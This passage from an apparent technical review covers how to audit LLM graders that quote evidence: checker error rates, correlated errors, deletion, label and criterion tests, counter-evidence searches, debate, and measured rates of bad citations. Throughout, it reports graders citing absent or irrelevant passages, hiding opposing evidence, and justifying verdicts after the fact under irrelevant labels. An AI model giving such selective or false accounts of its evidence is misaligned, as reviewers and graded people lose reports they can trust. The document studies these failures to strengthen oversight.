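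GPT-5-mini, which led on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which led on support, had both also voted on the labels. On the 378 split decisions, which a person had settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on support. The results therefore still support using a cheap checker, but Claude Opus 4.6's lead may be partly due to its own votes. All of these results come from a single document.

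The study's main score is F1, which ignores the bad citations that a judge correctly rejects:

F1 = 2 × sound accepted / (2 × sound accepted + misses + false alarms)

F1 can mislead in the same way as accuracy. On relevance, where 79.3% of the citations were sound, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.885. Six of the eight real judges scored lower, yet they were better than such a judge because their Cohen's kappa showed agreement with the labels well above chance, while accepting everything gives a kappa of 0.

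Models with similar F1 scores can also differ in how often they make each kind of error. On support, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.649, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the sound citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. A developer who wants to miss few bad citations would choose GPT-OSS-120B, but it would wrongly reject almost half the sound ones.

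Leung and colleagues found that the judges rejected at least 86% of the claims with even the subtlest kinds of edit. Verma's models caught a far smaller share of the hard errors. One likely reason is that many of the edits made the claim contradict its source, while a wrong page usually doesn't mention the point. A grader's bad quote can contradict the verdict or fail to address it, so a test needs both kinds.

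The two papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Verma means a sound citation that the model flags, while Leung and colleagues mean a bad citation that the judge accepts. Comparing published checkers therefore requires knowing how each paper defines the term.

### What a flag proves

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim with passages from European guidelines and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search settings and checked by hand all 606 cases in which GPT-4.1-mini had initially labelled a claim refuted.

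| What the audit found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline didn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number. Many of the cases were the same claim repeated across runs and settings. Of the 160 distinct claims, 59 contradicted the guideline, and the checker misjudged 75. The labels are also imperfect, because a clinical expert confirmed the hallucinations but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the 235 checker errors.

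A flag is therefore a reason to review a verdict, but acting on it automatically can do harm. In this system, GPT-5.4 rewrote every claim the checker had refuted. Of the 75 claims the checker had wrongly refuted, the rewriting made 15 false. Reversing every flagged verdict would likewise make some correct grades wrong.

Claims that the check doesn't flag can also be wrong. The expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. Because the researchers had deliberately included claims that a second model disputed, they reweighted the result and estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

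The checker accepted 14,274 claims, so an error rate of 3.2% among them implies that it missed about 450 errors, compared with the 284 it caught. By that estimate, it caught only about 39% of the errors, although the interval runs from 23% to 75%. Its overall accuracy was about 95%, roughly what it would have been if it had never flagged anything.

The paper also reports genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers. That figure counts only errors the checker was still flagging at the end, so it leaves out errors the checker had accepted.

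### Shared errors between grader and checker

A checker is most useful when it is right about cases the grader got wrong, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

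Newer measurements suggest that changing provider helps less than hoped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when they chose the better of two responses. The correlation averaged 0.42 for the most capable models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

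Between frontier models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. That seems to recommend a small model as the checker, but the small models were also wrong much more often. If the grader's error rate is *p*, the checker's is *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

share of items both get wrong = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

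The frontier models averaged an error rate of 11% and the small ones 34%. With a frontier model as the grader, the formula gives these approximate results:

| Checker | Grader's errors it repeats | Correct verdicts it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from another provider | 48% | 6% |
| Small open-weight model | 43% | 33% |

The small model repeats slightly fewer of the grader's errors, but it rejects a third of the correct verdicts, so low error correlation alone does not make a good checker. If the frontier checker's errors were independent of the grader's, it would repeat only 11% of the grader's errors.

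There is similar evidence from rubric grading. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared 84 high-confidence errors by the decision model Jev with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given 50.3%. Human raters disagreed on most of these items that had several ratings, so some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. Sending Jev's less confident verdicts to one of these judges improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

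In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues gave all 606 flagged cases to GPT-5.4, a model from the same company as the checker. GPT-5.4 repeated 113 of the checker's 235 errors. Keeping only the 383 flags on which both models agreed would raise the share that are right from 47% to 61%, but would lose 50 of the 284 real hallucinations. Some of the 113 may be mistakes in the audit rather than the checker, since both models disagreed with the audit.

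None of these studies paired a grader that quotes its evidence with a separate support checker. The checker has a narrower task than the grader and works from one passage, so the two may share fewer errors than two judges doing the same job. Using a different provider for the checker is still sensible, but it doesn't replace measuring the checker's errors.

### A minimum test set for a new checker

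About 450 items are enough for a first estimate of both error rates. The numbers below are suggestions based on the margins of error they give.

| Items | Number | How to make them |
|---|---|---|
| Sound quotes | 200 | take them from the grader's output, for both pass and fail verdicts |
| Wrong sentence | 100 | replace a sound quote with another sentence on the same topic from the same text |
| Reversed meaning | 50 | clip a quote from a sentence that denies it, or edit the graded text so that the quoted sentence contradicts the verdict |
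| Partial support | 50 | use a quote that covers only one of two required parts |
| Wrong verdicts | 30 or more | collect verdicts that people have overturned, with the quotes the grader gave |
| Unrelated quote | 20 | take a quote from a text on another subject |

With 200 sound quotes and a false alarm rate of 10%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. With 100 wrong sentences and a miss rate of 50%, it is about ten points. The unrelated quotes show only whether the checker works at all, so their results should not be included in any average.

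The overturned verdicts are included to check whether the checker makes the same errors as the grader. It probably does if it accepts many more of the bad quotes from those verdicts than of the planted ones. With thirty items, the developer can detect only a large difference, so they should keep adding more.

Two people should label every item separately, including the planted errors, because a replacement sentence sometimes supports the verdict after all. Simple rules are safer than a language model for planting the errors. When Verma had a model alter the legal passages, it often changed text unrelated to the citation being tested.

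The developer should test the checker with exactly the same prompt and surrounding sentences it will get in use. The developer should run the whole set at least twice, since a checker may not give the same answer each time. The results should report the misses for each kind of error separately from the false alarms. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. In the legal study, adding a few instructions to the prompt changed both error rates for every model.

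## Testing for selective quotation and after-the-fact justification

A quote can pass both the quote check and the support check and still mislead a reviewer, because the grader may have left out counter-evidence or picked the quote afterwards to defend a verdict it had reached on other grounds. Finding either problem requires searching the whole text again or rerunning the grader with something changed.

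### Ruling against evidence already listed

*Cherry-pick Override* measures how often language models give a one-sided verdict on two-sided evidence. The models checked factual claims and could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. One of the 150 claims that the benchmark labeled "conflicting" was "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

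In the two-stage condition, a model listed the evidence on both sides before it saw the possible verdicts. It then chose a verdict in a new context that contained the evidence and its list. The percentages below are shares of the claims labelled "conflicting".

| Model | One-sided verdicts, no list | One-sided verdicts after listing | Of these, opposing items on the model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
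| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had listed opposing evidence in about two thirds of their one-sided verdicts. The other two models had listed none in more than half of theirs, so they may often have overlooked or misread such evidence.

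Listing the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models, but part of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement came from answering "conflicting" more often in general. It gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, but wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more of the 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels. Two reviewers checked 20 claims and found none that both thought should keep the label. The paper also notes that the prompt encouraged the models to answer "conflicting" when evidence was mixed. With a neutral prompt and no list, one-sided verdicts rose to between 59% and 64%.

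A rubric grader usually has only "pass" and "fail" to choose from, so it must pick one even when the evidence is mixed. The paper excludes such forced choices from its definition of the error. A grader is at fault when it hides the opposing evidence from the reviewer, and a program can prevent some of this. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program rejects a "supported" or "refuted" verdict if the model rated passages in opposite directions, and replaces it with "not enough information". A similar program for graders could use the counter-evidence field to flag verdicts instead of replacing them. This works only if the grader fills in the field. In the two-stage condition, it would have caught 81 of the 155 one-sided verdicts.

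Confidence scores do little to separate errors from correct verdicts. In an earlier panel, average confidence was 0.90 for one-sided errors and 0.93 for correct one-sided verdicts. The probability of the verdict word was even less useful, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote its reasoning first and then chose a verdict word with a probability of almost exactly 1.

### When a label decides the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues looked for after-the-fact justification by changing labels that should have no bearing on the verdict. Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. There were five conditions:

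- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **Truth:** labels said which summary came from a language model and which from older software.
- **Flip:** the same labels were the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** a summary carried a credible-looking badge that meant nothing.
- **Reveal-after:** the model judged with the flipped labels, then saw the correct ones and could revise its verdict.

The researchers also compared three ways of judging. The models gave a direct verdict with a short explanation, worked through criteria such as accuracy and fluency, or used a method called Proof-Before-Preference. In this method, the model first writes notes with quoted spans, which it can't edit afterwards, and then has to score the summaries from those notes alone.

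After the labels were corrected, the models changed 76–85% of their direct verdicts and 76–82% of their criteria-based ones, but only 5–22% of those from locked notes. The advantage of locked notes may be smaller than it looks, because models using that method called 82–94% of the pairs a tie in the blind condition, which left them little to revise. Seeing the question a second time may also have caused some of the changes.

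Padding one summary with redundant text moved the criteria-based method's verdicts further toward that summary (by 9 to 14 percentage points) than the direct method's (4 to 11 points). With locked notes, the shift was at most 2 points. A rubric alone may therefore give a model more ways to justify a preference for length, for example by calling repetition "completeness".

The paper reports that explanations changed by an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. This is hard to believe, because a distance of 0.75 under the paper's formula, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, requires a cosine similarity of −0.5. That would be very unusual for two explanations of the same comparison. The padding test gave more plausible distances of 0.08 to 0.28.

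Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals. They also treat stability under changed labels as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A grader may ignore the labels in the test and still respond to a student's name.

Larger models can also follow a label instead of the text. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to catch answers that cited an outdated internet standard. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and its replacement. In one condition, they also saw a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations without that line and 1 of 24 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. When warned that the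 record was incomplete, every model except Gemma recovered most of the lost catches.

The same experiment works on a rubric grader. The developer runs the grader on an essay with the note "written by a top student", then again with "written by a weak student". If the verdict changes, but doesn't change when the developer reruns an identical prompt, the note influenced it. If the verdict stays the same, the test has ruled out only the influence of that note on that essay.

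### Deleting the span and grading again

A label test can show that something irrelevant affected the verdict, but not whether the quote did. Comparing the grader's quotes with passages chosen by people doesn't settle this either. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) trained a model only on correct verdicts, and the agreement between its quotes and human-chosen passages still rose from 0.493 to 0.564 (F1). The paper interprets this as better verdicts leading the model to better quotes. A model can therefore quote the passages a person would choose even if the quotes played no part in its decision.

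A more direct test is to remove the quoted passage. Suppose the answer reads "Back up your phone before you reset it. Open Settings and choose Reset. Copy your photos to a computer first if you want to keep them." The grader passes it on the backup criterion and quotes the first sentence. The test has four steps:

1. Grade the unchanged answer several times, to see how often the verdict changes by itself.
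2. Delete the whole quoted sentence and grade again with the same prompt.
3. In another copy, delete an unquoted sentence of similar length, such as the one about Settings, and grade that.
4. If the grader still passes the answer from step 2, delete its new quote as well, and repeat until the verdict changes or the grader has nothing left to quote.

If the verdict changes in step 2 but not in steps 1 or 3, it depended on the quoted sentence. That doesn't prove the sentence supports the verdict, so the support check is still necessary. For example, a grader that misreads "A factory reset erases all local files" as advice to back up will also switch to a fail when that sentence is removed.

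An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret because the remaining text may contain other evidence for it. The third sentence also advises a kind of backup, so a careful grader could still pass the answer after step 2. If the grader also passes it in step 4, when no advice about backups remains, the verdict must rest on something else, such as the answer's tone or length.

Fact-checking models sometimes behave this way. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with passages collected for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of them, and 33 of those verdicts matched the ones it gave with the right evidence. A 27-billion-parameter model did this on 21 claims, repeating its earlier verdict on 17. The models may have known some of the facts from training. A grader can't have learned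 a new student's essay in training, but it can have a general impression of the essay that remains after the deletion.

The test is useful only for verdicts that need a quote. It doesn't work when a grader gives a fail for missing advice, because deleting any sentence leaves the advice missing, so the verdict should stay the same whatever caused it.

### Grading from the spans alone

The opposite test keeps the quoted sentences and removes the rest of the text. The grader receives the criterion, the user's question and the quotes, and grades again. If it still gives a pass, the quotes are enough to justify a pass by this grader's standard. If it switches to a fail, the original verdict also depended on something else, which could be another passage, the context of the quotes or an impression of the whole text.

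The two tests tell a developer more together than separately. For a pass, the combinations are:

| After deleting the quotes | From the quotes alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fail | pass | the quotes are enough, and nothing else in the text replaces them |
| fail | fail | the quotes matter, but only together with other passages |
| pass | pass | the text has more evidence, or the grader passes almost anything |
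| pass | fail | the verdict rests mainly on something the grader didn't quote |

To tell apart the two explanations in the third row, the developer can give the grader an unrelated sentence from the same answer instead of the quotes. If the grader still returns a pass, its earlier pass from the quotes alone is not evidence that they support the verdict.

Grading from the quoted spans alone can't detect selective quotation. If an answer opens with "Back up your phone before you reset it" and later withdraws the advice, it will pass when only the opening sentence is quoted, because the test removes the withdrawal.

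### Replacing the criterion

Another test keeps the text the same but changes the criterion. Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that the TenetBench grader had judged to violate a clause of a professional code, then gave the grader each answer with a different clause. A grader that reads the clause should usually no longer find a violation, while one that reacts only to how the answer sounds should still find one.

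| Replacement clause | Changed to "not violated" | 95% interval | Replacements that applied anyway, in a sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from another profession's code | 0.913 | 0.876–0.940 | 0 |
| from the same code | 0.687 | 0.632–0.737 | 9 |

Random variation can't explain these changes. With the original clauses, three runs gave identical verdicts on all 300 answers, and 298 of those verdicts matched the ones from the main study.

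The second figure is lower mainly because clauses of the same code overlap. For example, a letter that hides an auditor's financial interest could breach both a clause on disclosure and a clause on honesty toward clients. The researchers read 30 of the same-code replacements without seeing the grader's verdicts and found that nine applied to the task. The grader still reported a violation for six of the 30, and five of those six were among the nine, so most of the unchanged verdicts in that sample were reasonable. If about 30% of all the same-code replacements applied, even a perfect grader might have changed only about 70% of its verdicts, which is close to the 0.687 observed. With only 30 pairs, though, the true overlap could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

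Overlap doesn't explain the violation verdicts that remained after the researchers replaced the original clause with one from another profession. The researchers suspected two prompt fields, which still described how the task threatened the original clause. But removing those fields barely changed the share of verdicts that didn't become "not violated", which went from 8.7% to 9.0%. The researchers then read 22 of the remaining violation verdicts. In 16, the new clause didn't apply to the answer, and the other six were unclear. The grader therefore reported a violation of an irrelevant rule for about 5% of the 300 answers.

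A changed verdict shows that the grader responds to the clause, but not that it applies the clause correctly, which Anichkov and colleagues measured separately against human labels. They also tested only one direction, so a grader that answers "not violated" whenever the clause and the answer are about different subjects would do well on this test, even if it often misses violations when the subjects match. The test also doesn't show whether the grader's quotes influenced its verdict, because it changes the clause but not the quotes.

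Before using this test on a rubric, a person should confirm that the text doesn't meet the replacement criteria. In the backup example, the replacement could be "tells the user to charge the phone". If an answer that doesn't mention charging still passes, the grader isn't reading the criterion properly.

### Searching for counter-evidence with a second model

None of these tests reliably finds an omitted passage. For that, a second model has to search the whole text:

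1. The model receives the text, the criterion and the user's question, but not the grader's verdict, quotes or explanation.
2. It copies out passages that speak for a pass and passages that speak against one, or reports that it found none.
3. A program runs the quote check and the support check on each passage.
4. The reviewer sees any opposing passages beside the grader's own quotes.

*Cherry-pick Override* includes a search much like this one. In a fresh context, each model had to say whether the evidence pointed both ways and copy out a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence for both sides on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had earlier given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict had been correct, they reported two sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The same models had given the original verdicts,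 so a second call to the same grader can recover much of the evidence it left out of its verdict.

The other two models did worse. GPT-OSS-120B found both sides on only 56% of the claims it had earlier called "conflicting", and Mistral Small 4 on only 54%. The paper had set a minimum of 70% for relying on a model's search, so it drew no conclusions from theirs.

If an opposing passage passes both checks, the grader's evidence was incomplete. The verdict may still be right, because the passage may be minor or the rubric may give credit for advice that the text later withdraws. If the search finds nothing, the evidence for the verdict is somewhat stronger. But even the two better models missed about a third of the conflicts they had ruled against, so the text may still contain counter-evidence.

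A person, rather than the grader, should decide whether the new passages change the verdict. If the grader reconsiders with the new passages, a changed verdict shows that they mattered, but an unchanged one leaves it unclear whether the grader weighed them properly or ignored them, as models in the two-stage condition often did with their own lists.

### Verified quotes chosen by an advocate

Research on AI debate offers another way to study accurate quotes chosen to win an argument. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge couldn't read. A program checked whether the debaters' quotes came from the passage. The judge could therefore trust that a verified quote was accurate, but not that it was fairly chosen, because each debater quoted whatever helped its own side.

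Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in that setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate can do better than a single advocate when the passage is hidden, because it brings out evidence the judge would otherwise not see. If one debater leaves out a damaging sentence, the other has a reason to quote it.

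A grader that quotes evidence for its own verdict is more like a single advocate than a debate. Carro and colleagues compared the two, using claims about science and technology instead of hidden passages. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

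The results for AI judges were mixed. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. This supports showing opposing quotes to a human reviewer more strongly than it supports letting another model settle the dispute.

A grading system could assign one model to defend the verdict and another to attack it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs, so a model told to attack a sound verdict will probably make a weak case, which is what a reviewer would want. But if the attacker shares the grader's mistake, its case against a wrong verdict may also be weak.

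Unlike the judge in the hidden-passage debates, a reviewer of grades can read the full text. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also had to rely on what the AI advocates told them. A reviewer can open the essay at the quoted sentence and read on, but doing this for every verdict would use up the time the quotes were supposed to save.

### Whether an audit needs the true cause

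There is a good case for skipping the causal tests in an audit. A student who appeals a grade needs to know whether the text and the rubric justify it, and what went on inside the grader doesn't change the answer. *Cherry-pick Override* draws a similar distinction, proposing that one component produce the verdict and another decide whether the evidence permits the system to issue it as the official result. On this view, a quote found after the decision is acceptable if it would have been a good reason for the decision.

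This view also fits the fact that a verdict can be correct even when the evidence didn't cause it. When *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* withheld the evidence, 27 of the smaller model's 43 definite verdicts were still correct. An auditor who rejected all 43 because the evidence hadn't caused them would have rejected more correct verdicts than incorrect ones.

But a sufficient justification has to account for the whole text, so even an auditor who doesn't care about causes has to look for counter-evidence.

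The view is weakest when a text could justify either verdict. Suppose two students hand in equally borderline essays, and the grader passes the one labelled "top student" and fails the other. A reasonable examiner may accept the quote given for each verdict, so an auditor who reads the essays one at a time will find nothing wrong. The auditor can detect the unfairness only by changing the label on an essay and comparing the grader's verdicts.

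Language models aren't yet a dependable substitute for an expert in judging whether a justification is sufficient. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models' ratings of passages extracted from European Court of Human Rights cases with a legal expert's ratings. Most models reached only fair agreement with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient, and with 30 documents even that result was unreliable. The models also often disagreed with one another.

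It makes sense to audit individual verdicts to check whether they are justified, and to test the grader to find out what causes its verdicts. A developer can run the deletion, label and criterion tests on a sample of a few hundred verdicts before using the grader, and again whenever the model or the prompt changes. The routine audit should include the search for counter-evidence, because an omitted passage can make a particular grade wrong.

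## How often graders cite false or irrelevant passages

Very few studies have measured how often graders cite bad evidence, which determines how much checking they need. TenetBench found that 85 of 1,343 quotes from a rubric grader did not occur in the answers, and this appears to be the only published count of its kind. Essay scoring seems to have no comparable figure, since the RULERS paper defines an audit rate but doesn't report one. Other studies of graders have taken related measurements, such as whether a span was in the right place. The most detailed figures come from studies of models that write answers or extract citations.

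### Marking errors in translations

Graders of machine translation mark the span of text that contains each error. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had four models return each span both as text and as character positions. For every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the text the model had returned. The models miscounted characters, which isn't evidence that they invented quotes. The researchers fixed the positions by searching for the returned text and taking the first match.

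Taking the first match can also select the wrong occurrence of a quoted span. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports that in one set of English–German translations, 21% of the marked error spans appeared more than once, often because they were punctuation marks or short common words. Its grader therefore adds some surrounding words to these spans.

It is harder to measure whether the spans mark real errors, because people disagree about that too. Almaghout and colleagues counted two spans as a match if they shared at least one character. On translations from 2023, human annotators reached an F1 of 0.51 with each other, and the models reached 0.39 to 0.44 with the humans. For minor errors, the humans reached 0.33 and the models only 0.12 to 0.17. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, also found only moderate agreement between models and people, but concluded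 that the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. A span that no annotator marked may still be a real error, so these agreement scores don't give a rate of false evidence.

### Grading clinical trials for bias

Medical reviewers grade clinical trials with standard questions about bias, such as whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 by having them answer these questions for 97 trials and explain their answers. When the researchers merged the answers into two categories, the models matched the human reviewers 90–98% of the time, depending on the type of bias. But the trial reports supported only 60–65% of the models' outputs.

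The true share of explanations with support is probably higher. GPT-5 judged support from only five passages of up to 1,400 characters, found by a keyword search, so evidence elsewhere in the report counted as missing. The models could also answer "No information", and a passage can't show that a report leaves something out. GPT-5 checked its own explanations as well as the other models', which may have helped it score highest. The models were asked for explanations rather than quotes, so the study doesn't measure how often a grader asked for quotes would invent them.

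*Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* counted a model's answer as correct only if its reasoning was correct too. Four models scored between 67% and 77%. These scores don't separate wrong answers from right answers with incorrect reasoning.

### The same verdict with different evidence

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether graders give the same evidence each time they repeat a verdict. Four models graded 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements on yes-or-no criteria. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. Average agreement across repeated verdicts was above 99%.

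The justifications changed much more, even though the models wrote them before their verdicts. A program extracted the main evidence, such as a number or a quoted phrase, from each justification and grouped the matches. The table gives the average share of runs in the largest group.

| Criterion | Evidence compared | Runs in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| uses a specific phrase about areas for growth | quote | 99% |
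| includes at least two project examples | quote | 96% |
| uses the active voice | quote | 82% |
| avoids absolute terms | statement | 47% |
| presents an action-oriented vision | statement | 35% |
| has at most 200 words | number | 19% |

The last row shows the clearest case of false evidence. A text has only one correct word count, so if the most common count appears in 19% of runs, at least 81% of the stated counts are wrong, provided the program extracted them correctly. The verdict can still be right, because a text of 150 words meets the limit whether the grader counts 140 or 160. Shergadwala recommends checking such criteria with ordinary code.

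Low stability is weaker evidence of a fault when a text offers several good reasons for the verdict. One run might cite "transform" as action-oriented and another might cite "lead", and both could be right. The grouping was also strict, so a reworded reason could count as a new one. High stability doesn't prove the evidence is genuine, since a grader that invents the same quote 90 times would score 100%.

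### Exact quotes in clinical answers

The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues gives the fullest breakdown of bad quotes, although its models wrote answers instead of grading them. Eleven of the fourteen models copied at least 94% of their quotes accurately, apart from formatting differences and ellipses. The other three were small models that did so less often. GPT-4.1-mini copied 66% accurately, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 69%, and GLM-4.7-Flash copied 79%.

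A judge model then assessed every claim that had at least one faithful quote. These are the totals for all fourteen models:

| What the quotes support | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the whole claim | 3,902 | 55.4% |
| part of the claim | 3,027 | 42.9% |
| none of the claim | 118 | 1.7% |
| the opposite of the claim | 2 | 0.03% |

Quotes that supported nothing were rare, and the three small models produced 86 of the 118 cases. These cases made up 11% of the small models' claims, compared with 0.5% for the other eleven models.

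Partial support was common even among models that copied almost perfectly. The study sorted the 3,145 claims with partial or no support by what was wrong:

| Shortfall | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the claim adds a point that the quote lacks | 2,725 | 87% |
| the claim is stronger than the quote, such as "must" for "should" | 293 | 9% |
| the claim covers more patients than the quote | 115 | 4% |
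| the claim turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

In one example of an added point, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about starting low-dose aspirin in the twelfth week of pregnancy. The passage it quoted recommended discussing aspirin but gave no starting week.

The main judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, seems fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its labels, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 between the two researchers). The choice of judge still affects the results somewhat. Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotes fully supported 73.5% of its cited claims when DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge, but 67.6% when GPT-5-mini was.

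The 1.7% rate is probably too low for graders. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write the questions from the guidelines so that the guidelines could answer them. They acknowledge that this was close to a best case for the models. A grader often judges texts that don't meet the criterion. If it wrongly passes one, any quote it gives must be false, irrelevant, incomplete or misleading, because the text contains no good evidence for the pass.

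### Real citations for the wrong issue

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin et al., 2026) studied a task closer to grading, because the model had to find evidence in someone else's text. DeepSeek V3 divided Italian tax-court judgments into legal issues and listed the laws, cases and principles relevant to each. Two tax-law experts checked the results for 50 judgments.

Of the 264 citations, 31 (11.7%) were classed as hallucinated. Twelve of these were concepts that the judgments mentioned but that aren't recognised legal principles. The other 19 (7.2% of all citations) were absent from the judgments.

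A filter then searched each judgment for the citation's wording, its standard identifier, or its number and year close together. It removed 29 of the 31 hallucinated citations and wrongly removed 7 of the 233 valid ones. Two of the 228 remaining citations (0.9%) were hallucinated. Both combined a number and a year from the judgment with the wrong court or other authority.

Even after this filter, the experts considered only about 72% of the citations relevant to the issue. On the 20 judgments that both experts annotated, each rejected 20 of the model's 72 citations. Only two hallucinated citations remained in the whole set, so at least 18 of the 20 that each expert rejected were real but irrelevant. The experts' own lists of relevant citations were almost identical (F1 of 0.97), so differences of opinion can't explain the rejections. With only 20 judgments, though, the 95% interval for the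 share of relevant citations is 54% to 90%.

The model also explained why the judge had cited some of the sources. The experts found that about a fifth of these explanations didn't match how the judge had used the source.

The filter does the same job as a quote check for a grader, and did it well. More than a quarter of the citations were still unsuitable, though, and only a support check or a person could have found those.

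### The measured rates

The table gives the rate of bad evidence in each study. "Writer" means a model that writes answers, and "extractor" means one that lists citations from a text.

| Role | System | Task | What counts as bad | Unit | Rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | TenetBench grader | breaches of professional codes | absent from the answer, even after tolerant matching | quote | 6.3% | 2026 |
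| Grader | four models, Almaghout and colleagues | translation errors | the positions and the quoted words don't match | span | at least 80% | October 2026 |
| Grader | three models, Liang and colleagues | bias in clinical trials | contradicted by the retrieved passages or not found in them | answer with explanation | 34–37% | September 2026 |
| Grader | four models, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* | bias in diagnostic studies | wrong answer or wrong reasoning | answer | 23–33% | 2025 |
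| Grader | four models, Shergadwala | word limit in performance reviews | wrong word count | justification | at least 81% | January 2026 |
| Writer | eleven models, Zhang and colleagues | clinical questions | absent from the source, allowing for formatting and ellipses | quote | 0–5.5% | September 2026 |
| Writer | three small models, Zhang and colleagues | clinical questions | same rule | quote | 21–34% | September 2026 |
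| Writer | all fourteen models, Zhang and colleagues | clinical questions | the quotes support no part of the claim | claim with a faithful quote | 1.7% | September 2026 |
| Extractor | DeepSeek V3, Piccioli and colleagues | tax judgments | absent from the judgment, or not a recognised principle | citation | 11.7%, or 0.9% after the filter | July 2026 |
| Extractor | DeepSeek V3, Piccioli and colleagues | tax judgments | irrelevant to the issue, according to experts | citation after the filter | about 28% | July 2026 |

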